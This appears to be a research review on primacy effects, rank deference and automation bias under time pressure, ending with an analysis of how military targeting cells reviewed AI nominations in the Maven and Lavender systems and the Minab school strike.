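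*Choosing one at a time?* (Basu and Savani, 2017) provides some indirect support. People chose among products and gambles described by numbers, where one option was objectively the best. They found it more often when the options appeared together than when they appeared one by one. This benefit persisted in all three experiments that gave people something to remember, but disappeared in another that added a load on information processing. So when options are visible together, demands on thinking seem to matter more than demands on memory. However, the experiments measured only whether people found the best option, so the results don't show where in the display the mistakes fell.

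Many computer displays fall between the two extremes, keeping a list of titles in view but showing the details of only one entry at a time, much as in the line experiment. People can look at an early entry again, but that takes a click and some time, and those who don't do it rely on memory. In that experiment, this arrangement produced a recency effect, which mental load didn't detectably change.

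None of these experiments combined a fully visible list, a randomly assigned mental load and a measure of how often people chose each position. The prediction that mental load amplifies primacy on a screen is therefore an inference from the mechanism. The prediction that a deadline amplifies it is safer, because being able to look back at early entries doesn't help people evaluate later ones they haven't opened.

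### Haste, fatigue and accountability within a single case

Experiments on impression primacy usually give all participants the same description of a person, with the favourable facts first for some and last for others.

In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) predicted that time pressure would strengthen primacy effects. They thought people who need an answer quickly "freeze" on the first plausible one and become less aware of alternatives and of evidence against it, while people who fear being wrong stay open longer. They ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers, varying time pressure and how much participants expected others to evaluate their judgements. The experiments covered ethnic stereotyping and numerical anchoring as well as primacy.

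Freund and colleagues (1985) ran three more experiments on impression primacy in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*. They varied time pressure in one experiment and fear of evaluation in another. They also varied how much a mistake could harm the person being judged, because greater potential harm should make people more careful. They report strong confirmation of their hypotheses in all three experiments and treat this as support for the 1983 findings.

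Fatigue had a similar effect to haste. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, Webster and colleagues (1996) found that students who had just taken a long final examination showed more impression primacy than students who were not tired. The difference disappeared when the students were accountable for their impressions. An examination can also leave people anxious or eager to leave, so tiredness may not be the whole cause. The tired students could evidently still weigh the later evidence when they had a reason to, which suggests that fatigue made thinking harder but not impossible.

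Accountability may therefore help more against fatigue than against a deadline, because people who have no time to read the later evidence cannot weigh it, however much they fear being wrong. Accountability also changes how people read the evidence only if they know beforehand that they will have to justify their judgement.

Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, attribute these results to a need for closure, which is a desire for any definite answer. People in this state tend to seize on early information to reach an answer quickly, then freeze on that answer to keep it. In their account, haste and fatigue increase this need, and accountability reduces it.

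A hurried or tired reader reviewing a single case will probably give too much weight to the evidence that comes first in the file. This error will count against the person or place in question if the file opens with a damaging report, and in their favour if it opens with an innocent explanation.

The implications for a choice among many cases are much less clear. Someone who freezes on the first report in one file may do the same in every other file, which would give the file at the top of the list no advantage. Shuffling the files would remove primacy among cases but would not change the order of evidence within each file. The two effects could also work in opposite directions, for instance if the first case on a list opened with the evidence against choosing it.

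The order of evidence within an option can still affect which option people choose. Rey, Le Goff and colleagues (2020), in *The primacy order effect in complex decision making*, gave participants 12 sentences about each of four cars. Two of the cars had the same good and bad points, but for one of them the good points came first. Participants strongly preferred that car, an example of impression primacy, and none noticed that the two lists were the same. The experiment did not vary time, load or fatigue, so it cannot show whether they make the effect larger.

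The need for closure plausibly also makes people seize on the first acceptable option in a list, which would make the impression experiments indirect evidence for satisficing theory. But fatigue increased primacy in Webster and colleagues' students and seems to have reduced it in Bhui's experiment with pictures, so results for one kind of primacy cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

### The amplifiers compared

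The strength ratings below apply to the claim that the condition changes the primacy effect. Some of these studies give better evidence on other points, such as how difficulty affects people's standards.

| Amplifier | Direction found | Kind of primacy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline of about a second, two options | More primacy | Among options | Weak to moderate: Carney and Banaji assigned the haste, but the difference between their groups could be chance |
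| Three-second deadline, many visible options | Advantage for whatever people look at first | Among options, by order of viewing | Suggestive: Reutskaja and colleagues had no unhurried group |
| Harder options | Lower standards, which should increase primacy | Among options | Weak: Caplin and colleagues show the lower standards clearly but not a larger position effect |
| Little knowledge | Less primacy in short sequences, no late advantage in long ones | Among options tasted in turn | Weak: Mantonakis and colleagues had very small groups and did not assign knowledge |
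| Mental load, options gone at the time of choice | Less primacy early in the session | Among options | Moderate: Bhui assigned the load, but its effect did not last |
| Mental load, options that people can reopen | No detectable change in a recency effect | Among options | Moderate: Duffy and colleagues had many trials, but the load was mild and time was ample |
| Mental load, all options in view | More primacy predicted | Among options | Inference only |
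| Fatigue | Less primacy | Among options | Weak: Bhui compared early with late trials, and the fall was much smaller in his second experiment |
| Time pressure | More primacy | Impression | Fairly strong: repeated experiments, though from closely connected researchers |
| Fatigue | More primacy | Impression | Moderate: one experiment, by Webster and colleagues |
| Accountability or fear of error | Less primacy | Impression | Fairly strong: several experiments with different ways of raising the stakes |

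## Experiments with machine rankings and advice under time pressure

A machine ranking, unlike a rotated ballot, is supposed to put the best entries first, so a reader who favours the top may simply be using good information. This makes experiments with rankings harder to interpret than those with surveys and ballots. People strongly favour the top entries, even when researchers have secretly reversed the list, but the experiments rarely show whether they do so because they see those entries first or because they trust the machine's ranking. The clearest findings about time pressure come from experiments with a single piece of machine advice. Hurried people tend to follow such advice more, including when it is wrong, if they see it before forming their own view.

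### Telling primacy from rank deference

Suppose software puts the best of ten entries first 60% of the time, while a hurried reviewer working alone would find it 40% of the time. The reviewer does better by taking the top entry than by searching.

Relying on the rank is a mistake when the ranking is less accurate than the reader believes, or when the machine ranked the entries by something other than what the reader must judge. For example, being at the top of a list sorted by urgency is no evidence that an entry is correct. A reviewer who copies the ranking also cannot catch its errors, which is usually what the reviewer is there to do.

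To separate rank deference from primacy, an experimenter has to vary an entry's position and its displayed rank independently. The same entry could appear first or last in a list of ten, with a label that gives its machine rank as 1 or 10. Telling readers that the list is in order of arrival would explain why the ranks are out of sequence. Here are some invented results:

| Invented share choosing the entry | Labelled rank 1 | Labelled rank 10 |
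|---|---|---|
| Shown first | 45% | 30% |
| Shown last | 35% | 20% |

Each column holds the label fixed, so the 10-point gain from moving the entry from last place to first measures primacy. Each row holds the position fixed, so the 15-point gain from the better label measures rank deference.

An ordinary ranked list contains only two of these four versions, the top entry with rank 1 and the bottom entry with rank 10. The gap between them is 45 − 20 = 25 points, the sum of the two effects. If a deadline raised that gap to 40 points, the extra 15 could come from primacy, deference to rank, or both. The distinction matters because shuffling the list would counter primacy but not deference to a rank label that stays on the screen.

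### Search results in the wrong order

The early experiments used Google. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, gave college students ten search tasks and tracked their eye movements. Some students saw the results in Google's order, others saw the first two swapped, and a third group saw all ten reversed. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions were less relevant. Those with degraded results examined them more closely but were still less successful.

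Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating Accuracy of Implicit Feedback in Web Search*, used the same three orders and asked separate judges how relevant each result was. The two papers share five authors, so they should not count as independent evidence. Adding together the normal and swapped pages gives these totals for the top two results:

| Judges' view of the top two results | Pages where people clicked only the first | Pages where they clicked only the second |
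|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

When the two results were equally relevant, people clicked the first one five times as often as the second. When the second was more relevant, they still clicked the first more often, but by a much smaller margin. These comparisons rest on few clicks, because people clicked neither result on more than half of the 199 pages.

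Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, asked 30 science students in Dublin to answer 16 computing questions using what looked like Google. The software reversed the order of the results on some searches. Google's first-ranked result received 70% of first clicks at the top of the page and 10% at the bottom. The tenth-ranked result's share rose from 2% at the bottom to 41% at the top.

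These are gaps of 60 and 39 points, compared with 16 for good manners on the 1984 survey card. Relevance still mattered. When it was at the top, the tenth-ranked result would have received 70% of first clicks if only position had counted, and 2% if only relevance had. A separate group of 14 students, who saw the results in random order, largely agreed with Google's ranking, so the low-ranked results did look worse.

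Ten years later the effect was smaller in a replication with 25 German students. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski found that Google's best result received about 80% of first clicks when it was at the top of the page and about 50% when it was at the bottom. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. Most of them were studying library science or a related subject, and half of the tasks asked for a particular web page, which is often easy to recognize from its title. Each group had only about eight people, so a difference from the earlier experiments could also be due to chance.

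All of these experiments measured clicks, and a click on a search result is easy to undo. They are therefore better evidence of which entries people inspect than of which ones they finally accept.

### Position or trust

Secretly reversing a list changes both an entry's position and its apparent rank, so the large gaps in the Google experiments combine primacy with deference to rank. Joachims and colleagues thought trust in Google explained the gaps, because people looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked far more on the first. But early stopping also played some part, since when people clicked the first result on an ordinary page, the eye tracker had recorded a look at the second only 57% of the time.

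Keane and colleagues leaned towards satisficing as the explanation. Two of them had found the same bias when the results appeared as a plain text list that didn't look like a search engine. They had also found that a good result attracted more clicks when poor results followed it than when other fairly good results came before it, which is what would happen if readers took the first good enough entry. Neither finding is decisive, since people may expect any list of search results to be in order of merit.

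Shuffling a machine's recommendations removes the link between position and relevance, but readers who don't know about the shuffling may still trust the order. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018), Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues studied ten million recommendations of related articles in a digital library and a reference manager. The software shuffled some sets and left others in their original order. People clicked more on the top positions regardless of how relevant the articles were. With so many recommendations, chance is unlikely to explain the result, but the experiment does not show how much of the preference came from trust.

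A change at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, comes closer to holding the displayed score fixed. Readers vote on answers, and until August 2009 the sites listed those with equal scores from oldest to newest. They then began ordering ties at random. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. This understates the advantage of first place over last, because a random order also sometimes puts the older answer first.

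Equal scores rule out deference to the score itself, so this is better evidence of primacy than the Google experiments. Some readers may still have assumed that the site had a reason for putting one tied answer above another. The scores also came from people's votes rather than a machine's prediction. An earlier analysis of the same change pooled all the data and found no significant effect.

Rank may influence which results people open without influencing what they think of them. In three experiments with search results about Covid-19, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) found that participants' trust in accurate information was unrelated to its rank, and that they strongly distrusted misinformation even when it ranked high. Judging a nomination on its merits is more like rating a given result than choosing which link to open. But participants had probably already heard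 a lot about Covid-19, and they might defer more to rank on a subject they knew nothing about.

### When the pull of the top gets stronger

Evidence on what amplifies primacy effects in ranked lists is limited. On Stack Exchange, the preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page. Satisficing theory predicts this, since comparing all the answers takes more work when the list is longer. But questions that attract many answers may differ in other ways from those that attract few.

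There is also some evidence that task difficulty amplifies primacy effects. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) placed the result people needed at different positions on the page. People took longer and succeeded less often when it was lower down, and the effect was greatest when they were looking for a piece of information instead of a particular website. Finding information usually requires more reading, because the title alone may not show which page contains it.

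The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. In *In a Hurry*, Allen and colleagues tested searchers with no time limit or limits of two, five or eight minutes, and with four layouts of the results. The limits considerably affected performance, but the study found no interaction between time limit and layout. It did not vary the order of the results, so it cannot show whether a deadline made searchers favor the top results more. Allen and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which using a medical search system improved accuracy by 32% when time pressure was low but by only 6% when it was higher.

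Indirect evidence suggests that a deadline would strengthen the pull of the top results. In Hamburg, students who saw the results in reverse order looked at the page for an average of 37.6 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds for those who saw the normal order. They seem to have made up for the bad ranking by reading longer, and half of their first clicks went to the best result, at the bottom. A reader with 15 seconds could not compensate this way. Schultheiß and colleagues gave everyone the same three-minute limit per task, so this is an inference from viewing times.

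### Advice that comes before or after a person's own answer

Experiments with machine advice usually give people one recommended answer instead of a ranked list. Because they don't put options in an order, these experiments are evidence about rank deference and automation bias, not primacy. Their advantage is that researchers can plant wrong advice and count how often people follow it.

Wrong advice causes mistakes even when time pressure is not the issue. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023) had people look for conflicts between aircraft in a simulated air traffic control task. People with an automated aid were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

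*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) added time pressure. Participants acted as doctors for sick aliens and used a set of logical rules to choose one of several medicines. The machine recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw this advice before answering. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

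In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with two timers on the screen. One timer counted down the whole session and the other allowed a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. In the table, "bad" advice is advice that was wrong or second-best. A second-best answer earned half a point, and the machine alone would have scored 70%.

| When advice came | Followed bad advice, no timers | Followed bad advice, timers | Score, no timers | Score, timers |
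|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person's answer | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| After the person's answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| Before, after or never, at random | 50% | 44% | 73% | 73% |
| Never | – | – | 66% | 51% |

When the advice came first, the timers raised the rate of following bad advice by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. When it came second, the increase was 8 points and only marginally significant. These increases differ by 10 points, with a standard error of about 9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing the hurried groups directly gives better evidence that the order matters, since people followed bad advice significantly more often when they saw it first (59% against 44%).

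Some of the 18-point rise may have causes other than deference to the machine. About half of the bad advice named a medicine that worked but was not the best, and people could easily check that it worked. A satisficer who checked it would choose it and stop looking. Hurried people might also have chosen that medicine without any advice. The unaided group's fall from 66% to 51% shows that haste led to more mistakes generally.

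It was also partly sensible for hurried people to follow the machine more. The machine scored 70%, only 4 points more than people working alone without a timer but 19 points more than people working alone with one. When hurried people saw the advice first, they scored 74%, which was better than the machine. They caught some of the machine's mistakes, though fewer than people with more time did.

The first experiment, with 159 people, gave a weaker result. Each person alternated between working with and without timers in five-minute sessions, and the rate of following bad advice rose only from 51% without timers to 56% with them, which was not significant. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers were removed, which would have reduced the measured effect of time pressure. This also suggests that people may carry habits from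 hurried work into quieter periods, although a few five-minute sessions are weak evidence of what happens over weeks.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

In the most recent experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with a machine's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The machine was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

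Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far each expert had moved from the first estimate towards the machine's, on a scale from 0 for no movement to 1 for full adoption:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − machine| + |final − first|)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw a machine estimate of 40% and then answered 30% would score 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

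However, the experts did not adopt wrong conclusions more often under time pressure. A tumour share of 25% is a threshold for one kind of DNA test, so each estimate also implied a yes-or-no judgement. Experts who had been on the right side of the threshold followed the machine to the wrong side in 19 of 280 cases with time pressure and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7%. Given the sampling error, time pressure could still have raised or lowered this rate by around 4 percentage points.

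When experts made this mistake, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. That is doubtful on these figures, since each average comes from 19 cases and the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6.

The rise in reliance is also less certain than it looks. People who estimate the same image twice give somewhat different answers even without advice, and haste probably makes their estimates less consistent. This formula counts any change as reliance, including a change away from the machine's estimate. A group that repeated the task without the machine would have shown how much of the rise came from inconsistency. Still, the increase is in the same direction as in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, and the experts also saw the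 advice before giving their final answer.

### Why some hurried people ignore the machine

Swaroop and colleagues describe other experiments, by Cao and colleagues, in which people made an initial decision before seeing advice. Giving people less time to look at the problem did not consistently increase their reliance on the advice, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it.

The timing of advice explains this fairly well. A hurried person taking the easiest course will accept a machine's advice if it comes first, which saves time, but will ignore it if they already have an answer, because considering the advice is extra work. Machine rankings resemble advice that comes first, since the reader usually sees the order before judging any entry.

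Not every result fits this explanation. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people search X-ray images of luggage with no aid, a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. In one condition, people had 4.5 seconds per image. Those with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, which means they often rejected good advice. Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment. In the alien puzzles, by contrast, advice helped hurried people whether it came before or after their answer.

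Differences between the tasks may explain the different results. In the alien puzzles, each recommendation came with a short reason that people could check against the rules on the screen. A person who disagrees with an aid about a shape in an X-ray image has no such rules to check and may trust their own judgment instead. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied both the aid's reliability and the time available. People with less time depended more on the aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when it was not.

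Suppose a hurried person working alone would be right 70% of the time. Each time they copy an aid that is right 95% of the time, their chance of being right rises by 25 percentage points, but if the aid is right only 60% of the time, it falls by 10. Someone who knows the aid's accuracy can adjust how often they copy it, but that accuracy is difficult to learn on the job if nobody finds out afterwards which decisions were wrong.

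### Experience, confidence and stakes

People who know more about a task seem to rely less on the machine. The pathology experts' reliance fell by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience (under 5 years to over 15). It also fell slightly as their confidence in their unaided estimates rose.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the machine's label was wrong, 66.0% of the tutors' answers and 75.5% of the public's were wrong too. The groups did not differ significantly when they had no machine suggestions, so the tutors' advantage seems to lie partly in resisting bad advice. Neither study randomly assigned knowledge, and experienced people may differ from others in how much they trust software as well as in skill.

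The pathology experts, however, relied more on the machine when they felt confident about the answers they gave with its help. Rosbach and colleagues treat this confidence as a possible cause of greater reliance, but it is equally plausible that reliance increases confidence, because people feel surer of an answer when a machine agrees with it.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide, but they also tended to defer more to the machine when it was wrong. The increase in deference was a trend, not a firm result. If it holds up, either participants did not use the extra time to check the machine's answer, or their checking did not work. Accountability reduced impression primacy in the laboratory experiments described earlier, but it may not also reduce automation bias.

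### Ranked lists, deadlines and yes-or-no review

The experiments closest to military work varied time pressure but not list order. Rice and colleagues' participants looked for targets with an aid that offered a diagnosis, not a ranking. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people acted as missile strike planners and matched missiles to missions with the help of automation. The schedule tightened towards the end of the mission, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from that of practice.

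A limited search found no experiment that varied both list order and deadline while people judged each entry yes or no. The search did not cover research on fingerprint or face-recognition examiners, who also work through candidates ranked by software, so such an experiment may exist there.

Until someone runs such an experiment, predictions about yes-or-no review are inferences. The advice experiments suggest that a deadline would make reviewers agree with the machine more when its verdict is already on the screen. This would not necessarily produce a primacy effect if every entry carried the same recommendation to approve. If the machine expressed more confidence in the top entries, the extra agreement would favour them, but through rank deference rather than primacy.

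The effect of a deadline could also depend on what happens to entries that nobody has time to check. Suppose a reviewer has twenty entries of equal merit, approves 60% of those checked properly and has time for only the first twelve. If unchecked entries lapse, the first entry has a 60% chance of approval and the last has none, so the primacy gap (first minus last) is 60 percentage points. If the reviewer instead approves the remaining eight unread, the last entry is certain of approval and the gap becomes 60 − 100 = −40 points, which is a recency effect.

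## What is reported about how targeting cells review machine nominations

Armed forces publish doctrine on how staff should review targets, but little about how long reviewers take or what happens to the entries they don't reach. Most public information comes from journalists, and much of that from anonymous officials. The fullest accounts concern the Maven Smart System, which American forces used against Iran in 2026, and Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. They describe people handling many nominations quickly, but give much less detail about how reviewers read a list.

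These sources deserve different amounts of trust. Officials who speak on the record risk being contradicted later, but they have an institution to defend. Unnamed officials may speak more freely, though readers cannot check what they know or why they are talking. Campaign groups publish under their own names but usually work from outside the military.

### How a nomination reaches the screen

Potential targets enter Maven by at least two routes. In one, computer-vision models search live satellite and drone feeds for objects of interest, and each detection appears in a yellow box on the user's screen, according to CSIS. Analysts remain responsible for checking the models' labels. The other route is the military's records of known sites, some of them many years old.

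The two routes produce different mistakes. If the software labels a bus as a missile launcher, an analyst may see the error in the picture, but an out-of-date record can look correct to someone who sees only the record.

Labelling errors seem to have been common, at least in the past. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. At 60% accuracy, a reviewer would have to correct about 40 of every 100 labels. But the data predate the Iran war by about two years, and CSIS reports dramatic improvement since an assessment from the same period. There are also several more steps between labelling an object and striking it.

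Once a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes weapons or units that could strike it and ranks these options, not the targets. Public demonstrations show users comparing the options by distance, fuel and time to strike.

The evidence that Maven also ranks targets is good but less direct. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use it to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare wrote for the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, and names no source for the ranking. However, Brennan, the Air Force officer who described Maven for the Washington Institute, also wrote that it prioritized targets. The New Indian Express attributes the same claim to March reporting by the Washington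 Post.

Reports differ on what the language model in Maven contributed. Klare credits the combination of Maven and Anthropic's Claude with generating the lists. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be right if Claude searches the intelligence and other software compiles the list, but that is conjecture. It is also unclear how the system measures importance, and whether reviewers work from the ranked list, the map or both.

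### The people who review it

Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is the most detailed public account of the review. It draws on military doctrine and interviews with more than two dozen people, who asked not to be named. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part in the process. Maven is now used between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews.

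Preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each one serves the operation's objectives, used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes in Maven, according to people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the school strike. These times are for preparing a list and don't show how long anyone then spent on each entry.

American doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a former senior intelligence official calls it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a new campaign. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it vetted them.

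### How many targets, and how many people

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS also reports a fivefold gain, but its source is an unnamed official in Manson's book, so it does not independently confirm her figures.

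Counts of actual strikes are lower. There were more than 1,000 on the first day and, by a White House count that Klare cites, more than 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. Newser reported more than 5,500 strikes by around the twelfth day, when the first findings about the school emerged. On these figures, the pace was roughly 400 a day from the second day to the twelfth and a little under 300 a day after that.

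The best-known staffing figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven could perform as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. CSIS does not explain how the assessment measured performance, and an exercise cannot show how many civilians a cell's mistakes would kill in a real war.

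Dividing the staff's working time by the number of targets gives a rough idea of the time available:

staff-minutes per target = (people on duty × minutes worked) / targets

Twenty people on duty around the clock supply 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 staff-minutes a day. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions, several of which are invented.

| Assumption | Staff-minutes per target |
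|---|---|
| 20 people always on duty, 1,000 targets a day | 29 |
| 20 people always on duty, 5,000 targets a day | 6 |
| 20 people in two shifts, so 10 on duty, 1,000 targets a day | 14 |
| 20 people always on duty, 342 targets a day | 84 |
| 20 people always on duty, 1,000 targets prepared over five days | 144 |
| 200 people always on duty, 1,000 targets a day | 288 |

The figures of 29 and 6 minutes combine numbers from different settings. The staffing comes from an exercise by an army corps, the 1,000 targets from a war run by a much larger command, and the 5,000 from a statement about what the software can process. Centcom probably had far more than 20 people working on targets, though the number is not public.

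Much of the review for the first day must also have happened earlier. A letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" for the initial strikes. The New Indian Express, retelling Bloomberg's account, reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days after diplomatic talks collapsed. That is very fast for so many targets, though longer than a single day.

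Even if the average is correct, the time spent on each target could vary widely. With 28,800 staff-minutes, a cell could spend three hours on each of 100 difficult targets and 12 minutes on each of the other 900. The average also includes the time of everyone who handles a target, so six people sharing 29 minutes equally would have less than five minutes each. And if reviewers rejected half of what they saw, they would have to review 2,000 nominations to approve 1,000 targets, at about 14 minutes per nomination.

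A modest daily total does not show that reviewers were careful either. Someone who spent 20 seconds on each nomination could approve 1,000 in under six hours. Only records of when reviewers opened and closed each entry would show how long they spent on it.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen. He could see little information about why the machine had flagged them.

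This is a named journalist's account of one unnamed soldier, so it shows that such clicking happens but not how often. The soldier may have shown automation bias, or the software may have made a run of good suggestions that deserved acceptance, and he may have changed his mind because he saw it do well. Other people might still have rejected the targets he accepted. From the brief description, he seems to have made a series of yes-or-no judgements rather than chosen from a ranked list.

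The most specific claim about review time comes from Gaza. In *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) reported for +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds checking that each target was male before authorizing a bombing (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The same source, whom +972 calls B., also said that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds" (quoted in Common Dreams). Early in the war, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind the machine's choices.

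Abraham's sources were Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian. That makes it less likely that the accounts were invented, but it doesn't show how typical the 20 seconds of review were.

The Israeli military disputes this account of how much judgement its officers exercised. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says that the computer's data is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. That position is compatible with a 20-second review, because an officer who is free to reject a name may still approve it after a brief look.

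The column also gives +972's figure for Lavender's error rate, which is 10% of the people it marked. Checking that a target is male would catch only the errors in which Lavender had marked a woman.

Lavender marked individual people for a different army, so the 20-second figure cannot be used to estimate the missing review times in Maven. The figure comes from someone who did the work, and it suggests only that review in at least one wartime system could become very short.

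### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so explanations of the strike rely mainly on what officials have told reporters.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images reviewed by Bloomberg show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

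The main record therefore continued to describe the site as a military facility. The satellite imagery targeting officials used was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. More recent images could have helped, because the Associated Press found features visible from the air that could have identified the site as civilian, as TribLive reported.

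Time pressure made it more likely that the old record would go uncorrected. IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* reports that analysts were trying to update information on thousands of sites before the attack. They started with what they considered upper-tier targets, mainly mobile missiles and aircraft that could threaten American forces. They put fixed sites, including the one that turned out to be the school, in lower tiers and had not updated all the records when the bombing began.

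The databases carried warnings that some records needed review. Three unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the school strike. American officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

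The role of AI is disputed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that they thought it was ordinary human error in wartime. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error was the probable cause. Unnamed sources made the same argument in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

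By September, officials directly involved in the inquiry had told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. The personnel expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. A Palantir spokesperson replied in the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

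The two versions are largely compatible. Neither claims that Maven mislabelled the school as a military base, since the wrong record already existed. The later version adds that people trusted the software to catch such a record and so may have checked less themselves. The September sources probably deserve more weight on this point, because they had worked on the full inquiry, while the March reports described preliminary findings. But those sources may also have had an interest in sharing the blame with a contractor's product, and Palantir has an obvious interest in denying fault.

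Outside bodies have criticized the failure to verify the target more than the software. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Amnesty International called the strike unlawful and asked investigators to examine whether AI played a role.

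None of these accounts attributes the error to the site's position on a list. The closest factor they report is the order in which analysts updated their records, but analysts set that order by threat and ran out of time for the lower entries. The school also apparently ranked high on one list and low on another, since it was among the recommended first-day targets while its record was in a lower tier for updating. It is unknown where the school appeared on any reviewer's screen, so blaming a primacy effect for Minab would be conjecture.

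### The military's defence of its review

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that AI tools help staff sift large amounts of data quickly while people keep final authority over what to attack and when. Other officials say humans approve every target. These statements are consistent with doctrine and with the Bloomberg account, in which the Minab site passed through several human reviews. Critics mostly accept that people approve the strikes but doubt they check enough first. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, for instance, fears human approval could become a formality.

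Targeting can get faster without cutting the time spent analysing each target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before such software, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took 100 minutes would have had 3 minutes of analysis. If software makes the same staff ten times faster, each target takes 10 minutes, which leaves room for the same 3 minutes. CSIS describes the first day against Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, and time saved on gathering data could account for all of that increase.

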